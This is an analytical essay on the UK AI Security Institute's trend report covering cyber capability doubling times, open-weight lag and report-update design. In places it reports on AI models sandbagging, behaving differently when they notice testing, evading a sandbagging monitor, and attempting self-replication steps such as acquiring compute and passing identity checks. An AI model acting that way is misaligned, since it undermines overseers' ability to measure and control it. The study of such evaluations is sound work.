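Because newer models gain more from a higher limit, raising it changes the trend as well as the scores. AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and recalculated the horizons:

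- One recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.
- At the frontier, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.
- For models released over the previous year, the trend became about 60% steeper.

Making a trend line 60% steeper divides its doubling time by 1.6. A doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth in a year. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the July comparison.

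The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, since the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same limit. It may be a point on the fitted line, which the strongest model can exceed. AISI's method may also have lowered it, because AISI used a penalised fit, which typically favours shallower curves. METR used a similar penalty by mistake until March and found that it generally made 80% horizons too short. A penalty also produces a definite horizon for a model that almost never fails. This is probably why AISI could give horizons for 50 million tokens in July, after writing in May that they were impossible to calculate without the 2.5 million cap.

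McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a range of token budgets wide enough to cover both amateurs and well-funded attackers, and comparing models at the same budgets. A tester can get the whole curve from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. A success after 10 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million. AISI can therefore continue its old series and measure new models more fully without testing them twice, provided a model would work in much the same way under a tighter limit.

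Old models are harder to deal with because AISI has to rerun them with the larger budget, and developers may have withdrawn them. Long runs are also expensive. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It also wants to define a minimum budget for each test, above which a larger budget no longer helps a model complete harder tasks.

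### How far open-weight models lag behind

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report also measures the gap between closed and open-weight models in months. For each leading closed model, the institute looked for the first open model that equalled or beat its score. The lag is the time between the two releases. If a closed model came out in January and the first open model to match it came out in June, the lag is five months.

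Using two outside sources, AISI reported that open models lagged closed ones by four to eight months. The range reflects the difference between the sources, not a margin of error. The lag was four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines public tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and up to eight months on METR's 50% horizons. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open models might concentrate on well-known public tests, or that their models might struggle more with long tasks.

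This method can't be used to calculate the lag for closed models that no open model has matched yet. A closed model released in January and still unmatched in December already has a lag of at least 11 months, but an average over only the matched models would leave it out and make the gap look smaller. AISI marked unmatched models on its charts.

For cyber, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, worked in the other direction, starting from two recent open-weight models and looking back for closed models with comparable results. It used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and the 2.5 million token limit, and added results from AISI's cyber ranges.

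| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised the results as a lag of four to seven months for both models. That estimate is correct for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, but too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, a cyber range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was itself behind the cyber frontier. AISI treated its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on a different set of tests.

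The change from the Trends Report's estimated gap of four to eight months to the later estimate of four to seven is weak evidence that open models have improved relative to closed ones, because the two estimates measure different skills and use different rules for a match. It is better to compare the later estimate with AISI's earlier cyber tests, in which open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months. The cyber gap therefore appears to have narrowed, although the new figure depends on two models and AISI has not published the earlier results in the same detail. The token limit does not seem to explain the change, since AISI found the same matches when it allowed 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 tasks.

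A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If open models lag by L months and horizons (the length of attack a model can complete) double every D months, the closed model's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long as the open model's. An eight-month lag with an eight-month doubling time makes it twice as long, and a lag of five and a half months with a doubling time of 4.7 months makes it about 2.3 times as long. Open models may therefore lag by fewer months than before while their horizons remain just as far behind.

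The measured lag is also shortest on the day an open model comes out. If no better open model follows for three months, the lag grows by three months, because the best open model still only matches the same closed model. The July figure does not predict when an open model will equal Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warned against using it that way.

Price differences make the gap smaller for some attackers. AISI gave all the models the same number of tokens, but developers charge very different prices for them. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts could make up for much of the cheaper model's lower reliability on tasks where it occasionally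 succeeds, but they don't help with a step it can never complete.

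## What the first Frontier AI Trends Report said and how its figures have aged

AISI first published its eight-month doubling time on 18 December 2025, in the first edition of its Frontier AI Trends Report. It based the report on tests of more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI began testing in November 2023, so it must have tested the oldest models well after their release. Besides cyber-attacks, the report covered biology and chemistry, software work by agents, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society and open models.

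The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not name the models in the report and told readers not to treat it as a forecast. DSIT added that it was not an assessment of real-world risks. The report contained no policy advice, but according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), ministers and officials would use it "to inform policy decisions". They therefore needed to know how long each figure would remain reliable.

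### The limits AISI stated

In an appendix, AISI warned that success in a controlled test may not carry over to real use, where delays, costs and the work of fitting a model into existing systems also matter. It called the results a snapshot that might leave out very recent models. It also warned that it might be underestimating models' abilities, and its cyber estimates did rise steeply in 2026 when it allowed models more tokens.

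The executive summary was less precise than the appendix. It began with the claim that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", but that figure referred to the length of cyber tasks models could complete, not to their success rate, which cannot keep doubling because it is capped at 100%.

### The headline claims a year later

AISI's *Blog* listed no second edition of the report as of 25 November 2026, so the newer figures come from separate posts. In the table, a claim "stands" if it is still true as worded and is "superseded" if a later result has replaced it. Where AISI's later work measured something else, the table gives the closest result.

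| Claim in December 2025 | What it rested on | Closest later AISI result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models complete about 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks | Average success on AISI's own tasks | About 85% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as reported by The Decoder | Superseded |
| First model to complete an expert-level cyber task | The same set of tasks | 73% success in April 2026, according to AISI | Superseded as a guide to ability |
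| Length of cyber tasks doubles every eight months | Time horizons at 50% success | 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026 by AISI | Superseded |
| Models struggle after the first flag in a cyber range | Three of the nine flags in one range | First completion of a full range, April 2026 | Superseded |
| Over 40% success on software tasks of an hour or more | Experts' estimates of task length | Doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's software tasks, May 2026 | Cannot be compared |
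| Models beat PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry | Private questions and written protocols | Tests of agents rebuilding biological AI tools, October 2026 | Lead stands; its size cannot be compared |
| Self-replication score rises from under 5% to over 60% | 11 of 20 simplified evaluations | Tests of agents escaping their test environments, March 2026 | Cannot be compared |
| Defeating safeguards takes 40 times the effort | Two systems | Automated attack on the best-defended systems, February 2026 | Cannot be compared |
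| Larger models are more persuasive | Conversations with people about politics | Study of flattery by models, April 2026 | Stands for the models tested |
| A third of people use AI for emotional purposes | Survey of 2,028 people | Study of whether models admit to being AI, June 2026 | Stands as a dated survey |
| Open models lag by four to eight months | Two outside sources | Four to seven months on cyber tasks, July 2026, according to AISI | Cannot be compared |

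The apprentice-level row is the cleanest comparison because AISI limited Mythos Preview to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same limit it had used for models going back to 2022. A higher limit therefore does not explain the rise from 50% to about 85%.

The expert-level figure needs more caution. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025, and AISI measured the 73% a year later with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so some of the rise may come from the token budget. AISI also has few expert-level tasks. The 70-task set it used to compare open and closed models in July 2026 had only 8, compared with 25 at apprentice level. With 8 tasks, reliably solving one more raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

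The PDF edition of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) first Frontier AI Trends Report gives the exact figure for software as 42%. This is an average over all tasks that would take a person more than an hour, so it does not show how models did on tasks that take a day. METR's results suggest that today's models would very likely score higher, but METR uses different tasks, so AISI would have to rerun its own to measure how much higher.

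Models outscored AISI's biology experts in the first quarter of 2024 and its chemistry experts in the third. They are unlikely to lose this lead, because the human scores are fixed and newer models are unlikely to score lower than older ones. AISI also reported that models were "up to 90% better" than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, so a model that did 90% better scored about 84%.

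### What the surveys and persuasion studies measured

AISI surveyed 2,028 people, selected to be representative of the UK population, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The executive summary gives the first figure as "over a third", which the survey is too small to establish, since sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way. The 4% is probably more useful for anyone worried about dependence, because the 33% includes people who chatted with a model for company only once.

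The survey measured use but not harm. AISI looked for evidence of harm in an online forum for users of AI companions. During one service outage, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, low mood or restlessness. This is good evidence that some people depend on these products, but the most upset users were probably the most likely to post, so the forum cannot show how common dependence is.

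In a separate survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. Newer models don't make these figures outdated as a record of that week, but the share could be very different at the next election.

The persuasion studies measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked to a model. Larger models changed attitudes more, and training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These findings describe what makes a model persuasive, so they could still hold even if a newer model were much more persuasive than any that AISI tested.

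### The 40-fold rise in effort against safeguards

The 40-fold figure compares how long AISI's experts needed to defeat two systems' safeguards against biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and at least 7 hours, or 42 times as long, for the second, which was released six months later.

AISI's executive summary correctly described this as a difference between two models. DSIT described it as a rise "between model generations", and Computer Weekly then wrote of "multiple model generations", which made a comparison of two systems sound like a series of measurements.

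AISI did not say whether the same developer made both systems, so they may not belong to the same series. If two developers made them, part of the gap may reflect how much each company cared about safeguards rather than six months of progress. AISI found large differences of this kind between recent models from different developers, even for the same category of request.

AISI did not predict that the effort would keep rising 42-fold every six months, and two data points are too few to support that prediction. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how much results vary around it. At that rate, a system released a year after the second one would take more than 12,000 hours to break, or over six years of full-time work for one person.

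AISI had other reasons to think some safeguards had improved. Several companies had added new layers of protection, including real-time monitoring of conversations, and the slower attack required a new jailbreak. But the improvement was uneven. It was often much easier to get answers to other types of harmful request, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

More capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on the effort developers put into them. A company can reduce that effort, so there is less reason to expect steady improvement in safeguards than in abilities.

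The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the best-protected systems had become much harder to misuse for biology. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software finds more of the jailbreaks, hours of expert effort will be a less useful measure of how safe a system is.

### The self-replication score

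AISI's self-replication benchmark, RepliBench, includes tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

These scores cover only 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, a detail missing from the executive summary. AISI gave no reason alongside the chart for leaving out the other nine. If those nine were harder, the score for the whole benchmark would have been lower. All the tasks are also simplified. In reality, a model would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing.

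A model's average success rate across a chain of steps is a poor guide to how often it completes the whole chain. AISI found that models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and stay there. For example, a model that succeeded 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% at each of two later ones would average 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time if it could not retry.

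Readers have drawn different conclusions from RepliBench. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* called the rise in scores particularly concerning, but also reported AISI's view that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, counted the original RepliBench study as weak evidence against autonomous replication, because models fell short on the subtasks. It counted a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence in favour, and judged that the gap between completing separate tasks and replicating under realistic conditions "remains substantial".

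Both readings are reasonable, because the scores rose quickly but did not show that any model could complete the whole process. The reviewers assessed the original study from spring 2025, so their judgement does not establish what the models of late 2026 can do.

### The cyber range that models could not finish

AISI wrote in December 2025 that frontier models "still struggle" with realistic cyber challenges that require success at several stages. Its evidence came from a simulated network with nine flags, and it showed results for the first three. Models were getting better at capturing the easiest one but rarely captured the second or third.

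Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 110 days after AISI published the report. It became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which is a different range from the one with nine flags, so the two results do not measure progress on the same test. Still, the general statement that models struggled with multi-stage attacks was out of date.

Results on long attacks can change suddenly because small improvements at each step compound. If a model's chance of passing each of 32 steps rose from 90% to 97%, its chance of finishing without retries would rise from about 3% to about 38%.

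### Behaviour that AISI had not seen

In the first edition, AISI also reported that models could sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse on a test, when told to. It had no evidence that they sandbagged or tried to copy themselves without being asked. To look for sandbagging, it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform.

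AISI's monitor found no sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts, which suggests that the true rate is below about 1 in 900 if the monitor misses nothing and the transcripts are typical. AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways the monitor could not detect. In a few transcripts, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

DSIT claimed much more broadly that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". This went beyond AISI's evidence even in December 2025, since a model is doing something nobody asked for if it changes its behaviour when it notices it is being tested. The July 2026 incident that AISI reported in its own testing made the claim plainly outdated. That incident involved attacks on outsiders, so it does not by itself contradict AISI's narrower findings on sandbagging and self-replication.

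### How the press and experts received it

Reporters drew opposite conclusions from the first edition. Computer Weekly reported in its headline that safeguards were improving, while *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025) described safeguards as lagging behind growing risks. AISI had not measured abilities and safeguards on a common scale, so its figures could not show which was advancing faster. Taken literally, the figures would contradict Werner's headline, because the safeguard measure rose 40-fold in six months while the ability measure doubled in eight.

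Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told reporters that AI development "continues to be very, very fast", according to Transformer. She called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story" but added that there was much to monitor.

Press and government accounts changed some of the report's figures. Transformer wrote that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but AISI had reported a ratio of odds, not probabilities. DSIT said the first expert-level cyber task required "up to 10 years of experience", where AISI had written "over 10 years", and Computer Weekly repeated DSIT's wording. Changing "over" to "up to" made the model's achievement sound smaller than it was.

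The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) led with a different finding, sandbagging, which AISI had seen only when testers prompted it. The October review was more technical, but it assessed the original self-replication study rather than the whole edition.

### Superseded figures in official documents

AISI published its revised doubling time in May 2026. On 25 May, DSIT's press release still gave eight months, and the page showed no updates since its publication. Ministers had reportedly told businesses in April that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, so an official looking for the government's estimate that spring could have found both figures.

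Departments normally leave old press releases unchanged, because each one records what a department announced on a particular day. There is more reason to update the Trends Report itself, because AISI was still directing new readers to it eleven months after publication. In late November 2026, AISI was inviting visitors to read it through a banner at the top of its blog.

### Which claims aged fastest

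A single new model was enough to overturn the claims about what the best models could not do. The finding about cyber ranges held for less than four months. Success rates in the middle of the scale also became outdated quickly because they had much room to rise. The doubling time changed when AISI added new models and started its trend line from a later date.

Comparisons with human experts stayed accurate for longer once models had passed the experts, but they became less useful. A minister who knows that models beat biologists on a set of questions in 2024 learns little from hearing that they still do. The persuasion findings and the link between safeguards and developers' effort have remained more useful, because they explain differences between many systems and do not depend on which model is strongest.

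The self-replication and safeguard figures may have become outdated as quickly as the cyber scores, but only repeating the same tests on newer models could show whether they have.

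## Keeping a recurring trend report current

The AI Security Institute said at the end of its first Trends Report that "we aim to publish regular editions of this report". DSIT was more definite in its press release, which described the report as "now becoming a regular publication". Neither said how often it would appear, and the institute gave no date for a second edition in the factsheet it published the same day.

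If "regular" means yearly, the second edition was due on 18 December 2026, so AISI was not yet late at the start of that month. AISI had not listed a new edition on its blog by 25 November, and its research pages of 1 and 2 December still linked to the report at its old address. The link is only weak evidence that there was no new edition, since AISI could put one at the same address.

### What AISI published instead

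The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists 41 blog posts from February to October 2026, slightly more than one a week. Some of them covered material that would belong in a second edition of the trend report, such as the speed of cyber progress in May and open-weight models in July. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) covered the monitoring of AI systems.

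Posts on cyber-attacks appeared in most months, but only two of the 41 posts concerned biology, both published on 26 October. They covered protein models and agents that rebuild biological AI tools, so they did not update the comparisons with human experts. AISI announced no repeat of its self-replication tests or its survey on emotional use.

The posts are also hard to combine because AISI changed the set-up to suit each question. For the Trends Report, it made ten attempts per task and plotted the task length at which models succeed half the time. The May post uses 80% success instead, and for the July comparison AISI made five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Each choice was reasonable, but a single trend line through the three headline numbers would be meaningless.

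### How quickly the figures age

The formula that converts the lag of open-weight models into a ratio of horizons also gives a rough idea of what an old report misses. If L is the age of the data in months and D is the doubling time, the length of task that models can complete has since grown by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

The newest models in the first edition came out in October 2025, so by December 2026 L was 14 months. AISI has published two values for D in cyber, eight months and a revised 4.7 months. A third comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimate as 5.7 months measured from 2024 and 9.8 months measured from 2019.

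The table shows the growth for four ages. It assumes that two months pass between the last data and publication, as in 2025.

| Age of the data | When a reader meets data this old | D = 8 months | D = 5.7 months | D = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | On publication day | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 months | Just before the next quarterly edition | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
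| 8 months | Just before the next half-yearly edition | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 14 months | Just before the next yearly edition | 3.4 times | 5.5 times | 7.9 times |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody tested whether models of December 2026 could complete tasks 7.9 times as long, and real progress comes in jumps when developers release new models. The result is also sensitive to D. AISI's range for the faster estimate is 4.1 to 5.0 months; over 14 months, 4.1 gives growth of 10.7 times and 5.0 gives 7.0 times. The calculation applies only to the length of cyber tasks.

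The same formula can help set a timetable. If readers can accept a frontier that has moved by a factor of k, the data can be at most D × log₂ k months old, where D is the doubling time in months. For a factor of two, that limit is D. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and two months of preparation, AISI would need a new edition every 2.7 months to stay within that limit. Each month it saved in preparation would allow another month between editions.

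Even a new edition is somewhat out of date when it comes out if it covers only released models. Inc. Russia reports AISI's warning that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. If that period is three months, the effective age of the October 2025 data rises from 14 months to 17, and growth over that period at the faster rate rises from 7.9 times to 12.3 times.

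Extending the trend from an old figure is a risky way to update it. AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber progress during 2026, and models still improved faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI had the most data and could not extrapolate safely for even a few months, so an official working from a 2025 chart will probably do worse.

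In December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC presumably meant organisations' assessments of their own networks, but taken literally, the advice also covers the cyber chapter of AISI's Trends Report.

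### Why a report falls behind

Writing and checking take up some of the time. The first edition, *AISI Frontier AI Trends Report (2025)*, by D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, appeared between seven and eleven weeks after its data ended, depending on when in October the last model came out. It lists at least 40 authors. In a report with many chapters, the finished ones have to wait until the last is done.

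Shorter documents can be slow too. AISI took about three months to publish its February estimate of the doubling time. It took longer to publish how far open-weight models lagged in cyber, which it measured internally during 2025 but did not publish until July 2026. AISI can move fast when it has a single model and a deadline, as it did with Kimi K3.

The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 may have added to the delay. Officials have to check a report on biological weapons and cyber-attacks for dangerous details, and AISI had to get this done under a new parent department. AISI has not published its clearance procedure, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks this adds.

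#### Tests that are too easy

AISI also needs tests that the newest models can still fail. It spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, where a model must break into the simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget.

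GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Because the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% of completed runs between one model and the next, AISI got no score from the middle of the scale, where differences are easiest to measure. By the Wilson formula, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 76%, and 11 in 11 are compatible with any rate above about 74%, so these results don't show whether the two Astra models differ.

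GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor still differ in cost. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with its predecessor, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. When success rates reach 100%, a trend report can keep measuring progress for a while by tracking the cost or time per successful run.

Much of the difficulty comes from the five months it takes to build a test. At the faster doubling time, the length of task that models can complete grows about 2.1-fold in that period. For a test to remain hard for a year after completion, its builders have to aim 17 months ahead when they start, at tasks roughly 12 times as long as those that are hard today. AISI's longest narrow task takes 12 hours, so a task 12 times as long would take almost four working weeks. To measure how long it takes people, AISI would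 have to pay several experts to attempt it.

#### Tests that change

A replacement test solves this problem, but its scores do not continue the old series. In Zero Energy, for example, a set-up error gave models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. Mathur reports that in the next version AISI will correct this error, strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and add a second starting point outside the network. If a model then solves six out of ten attempts, that result would not show that models have become worse since GPT-6.2 Astra.

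Models change as well as tests, and a trend report that plots only one point per model name can't properly show a result like the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's. Plotting both checkpoints, each at the date AISI received it, would show the improvement and date it more accurately.

#### Models and staff that are missing

AISI cannot plot a model it has not received, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. On a line that shows the best score so far, the absence of a record-setting model looks the same as a period without progress. The chart would need a mark at the date of each important model that AISI did not test.

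Urgent work may also have taken staff away from a second edition. AISI published seven posts in July 2026, but after disclosing its testing incident on 4 August, it published only one more by 28 September, about a tool for ending tests early. Staff may have been busy investigating the incident and repairing the test systems. The slowdown could also reflect summer holidays or AISI's pause of its riskiest cyber tests, which tend to produce its most newsworthy results. It is therefore only weak evidence that the incident delayed the report.

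### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test changes, testers can continue the series if some models have taken both versions. They use those models' results to measure how much harder the new version is, then adjust for the difference to put all the scores on one scale. School examiners use the same method, called linking, to compare exam papers from different years.

In this invented example, testers ran models 1, 2 and 3 on an old test. They then replaced it with a harder one and ran models 2 and 3 on that as well. Model 4 came out later, and they ran it only on the new test. The odds are a model's success rate divided by its failure rate.

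| Model | Old test | Odds on old test | New test | Odds on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | Not run | – |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | 20% | 1/4 |
| 3 | 94% | About 16 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | Not run | – | 80% | 4 |

A plot of the raw scores that switched tests after model 3 would show a fall from 94% to 80%. This fall appears only because the new test is harder. Models 2 and 3 took both tests, and each one's odds of success are 16 times lower on the new test. Model 4's odds of 4 on the new test therefore correspond to 4 × 16 = 64 on the old one, a success rate of about 98.5%. On the old scale the four models have odds of 1, 4, 16 and 64, so the odds quadruple with each model.

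Real results seldom agree as closely as those of models 2 and 3. If model 3 had scored 40% on the new test, its odds would have fallen by a factor of about 24, compared with 16 for model 2. Chance could produce such a gap, or the new test might require a skill in which model 3 is weak. Testers need several shared models because they couldn't detect this gap with only one.

Shared models should also score in the middle range on both tests. If the old test has 50 tasks, a score of 94% means three failures and odds of about 16. One fewer failure would raise the odds to 24 and change the link by a factor of about 1.5. Completions on Zero Energy can't be used for linking because GPT-5.6 Sol's odds were zero and the Astra models' odds were infinite. AISI would have to link its versions through a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed or the cost of a success.

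Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, links tests on a much larger scale in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many benchmarks, although most models have taken only some of them. The underlying formula is close to the one for time horizons:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − r)))

Here p is a model's expected score on a benchmark, q is the model's ability, r is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values of q, r and a that best fit all the known scores. The invented example is the simplest case, where a is 1 for both tests, so a factor of 16 in the odds means that the new test's difficulty r is higher by ln 16, or about 2.8.

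An index of this kind can outlast any of its benchmarks, because new ones come in as old ones drop out of use. But the fit can only place an old and a new benchmark on the same scale if some model has taken both, or if a chain of other benchmarks with shared models connects them. The index also reduces each model to a single number. That is acceptable for tracking general progress but not for AISI's purposes, since a minister needs to know whether hacking or biology capabilities improved. AISI could build a separate scale for each risk.

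A simpler method is to keep some of the old tasks. AISI did this in its open-weight comparison, leaving out 26 of its 96 narrow cyber tasks "to enable historical comparisons". This works until models solve nearly all the retained tasks. AISI then needs a proper link between those tasks and the others.

Linking adds little to the cost of a new test if the developers still offer the old models. At the median cost of a successful run, 12 attempts each with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would cost roughly $7,000 in tokens, which is small compared with the cost of five months of work on the range. AISI should do it promptly, because it can't run the old models on the new test once their developers withdraw them.

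### Five ways to publish a trend

Five designs are in use for recurring trend reports, each setting how often results are published and in what form. AISI has tried three of them.

| Design | Example | Freshness | Comparability | Cost | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | AISI's Trends Report | Data up to 14 months old before replacement | High, if the tests stay the same or AISI links them | High | Wide, but mostly at publication |
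| Interim updates | International AI Safety Report | A few months old | High for the claims they revisit | Medium | Moderate |
| Live tracker | METR's time horizons | Soon after each test | High, until models outgrow the tasks | Steady | Mostly specialists |
| Topic posts | AISI on open-weight models | Varies from weeks to many months | Low from post to post | Low for each post | Uneven |
| Release-triggered notes | AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Often days or weeks old | Low if each note uses a new test | Low to medium, but urgent | Wide when a model sets a record |

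An annual report is the best of these for readers who do not follow AI. It puts all the risks side by side, and in 2025 it came with a press release and a quote from a minister. A yearly schedule also leaves time to catch mistakes. Its weakness is the one shown by the arithmetic above.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research that Yoshua Bengio chairs, stays current through short updates between full editions. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that more than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second edition. Nobody can assemble such a group every quarter, so the team issued two updates between the first edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, on the subjects that had changed most. AISI has direct experience of this approach because it coordinated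 the interim version of the report in 2024.

Interim updates work well when readers can see which statements in the main report they replace. AISI published its new doubling time in a blog post, where someone reading the Trends Report would not find it. It could instead have attached a two-page update to the report in May 2026, withdrawing the eight-month figure.

METR adds models to a public tracker as it measures them, so readers can compare the latest time horizons with earlier ones without waiting for a new edition of a report. But frequent updates don't help if the tasks are too short to measure the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, at about the time the strongest models reached that length. The tracker was then up to date for weaker models but least informative about the ones that governments worry about.

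Updating a tracker can also erase its earlier figures. When METR corrected an error in its method in March, it changed time horizons that people had already quoted. The correction was right, but someone checking an old speech against the page would find a different number. Whoever runs a tracker should keep a dated copy of each version.

Topic posts let a team publish a result without waiting for anyone else. AISI has used them to explain methods in more detail than an overview has room for, and outsiders know about its revised cyber estimate only because of them. But topic posts are a poor way to track a trend. Teams write when they have something interesting, so a quantity that has hardly changed may go years without a post, and readers cannot tell whether it is stable or the institute has stopped tracking it.

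Notes about a new model reach the most people. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a blog post and a full technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). News outlets in Indonesia, India, Romania and the United States covered the result. The two-part format works well because reporters can use the post and specialists can check the set-up in the paper.

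However, these notes give a biased picture of the trend, because AISI is more likely to write one when a model does something new. If five models come out in half a year and only the two record-breakers get a note, readers may well conclude that every release is a big advance. The bias would disappear if AISI committed in advance to publishing a few standard scores for every frontier model it tests, including those that do nothing new.

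#### A possible arrangement for AISI

AISI could build a better design around such a commitment by choosing a small set of tests for each risk and running them on every frontier model. Each quarter it would publish the scores in a table, with a sentence or two on what had changed. For the annual edition, AISI would then interpret four existing tables instead of starting from scratch, and a note on a remarkable model would refer to scores that readers already knew.

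If a quarterly table took one month to prepare, its data would never be more than four months old. At the doubling time of 4.7 months, the frontier would have moved by a factor of at most 1.8 since the data were collected, compared with up to 7.9 for a yearly report that took two months to prepare.

To do this, AISI would have to give up the models' anonymity, because a quarterly table might add only two or three models, and anyone with a list of recent releases could guess which was which. Developers who accept appearing anonymously on a chart may object to having their models named in a table. AISI might satisfy them by withholding each model's results until the developer has released the model and fixed its urgent flaws, but the table would then be less current.

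Frequent updates can also lead people to overreact. A single model can change the estimated doubling time by weeks, and newspapers would report each change as an acceleration or a slowdown. AISI could publish scores every quarter but recalculate the doubling time only once a year, or when new results clearly contradict it. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have prompted an early recalculation in spring 2026.

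### Release dates and revisions

Government statisticians solved many of these timing problems long ago. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics governs official statistics such as unemployment and inflation, and the Office for Statistics Regulation checks whether departments follow it. Under the code's 2018 edition, producers keep a calendar of releases for the next 12 months and, where practical, give the exact date at least four weeks ahead. They also publish a revisions policy, correct errors as soon as they can, and tell users how large the changes are and why they made them.

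The code probably does not bind AISI. The legal definition of official statistics is broad and can include figures that a government department produces, and AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. But departments publish a lot of research that they do not treat as official statistics, and the Trends Report seems to be research of this kind. DSIT called it a "public assessment", and the factsheet is filed under "Guidance" on the government's website. Organisations outside the code's scope can adopt its principles voluntarily, and AISI could do so for its trend figures.

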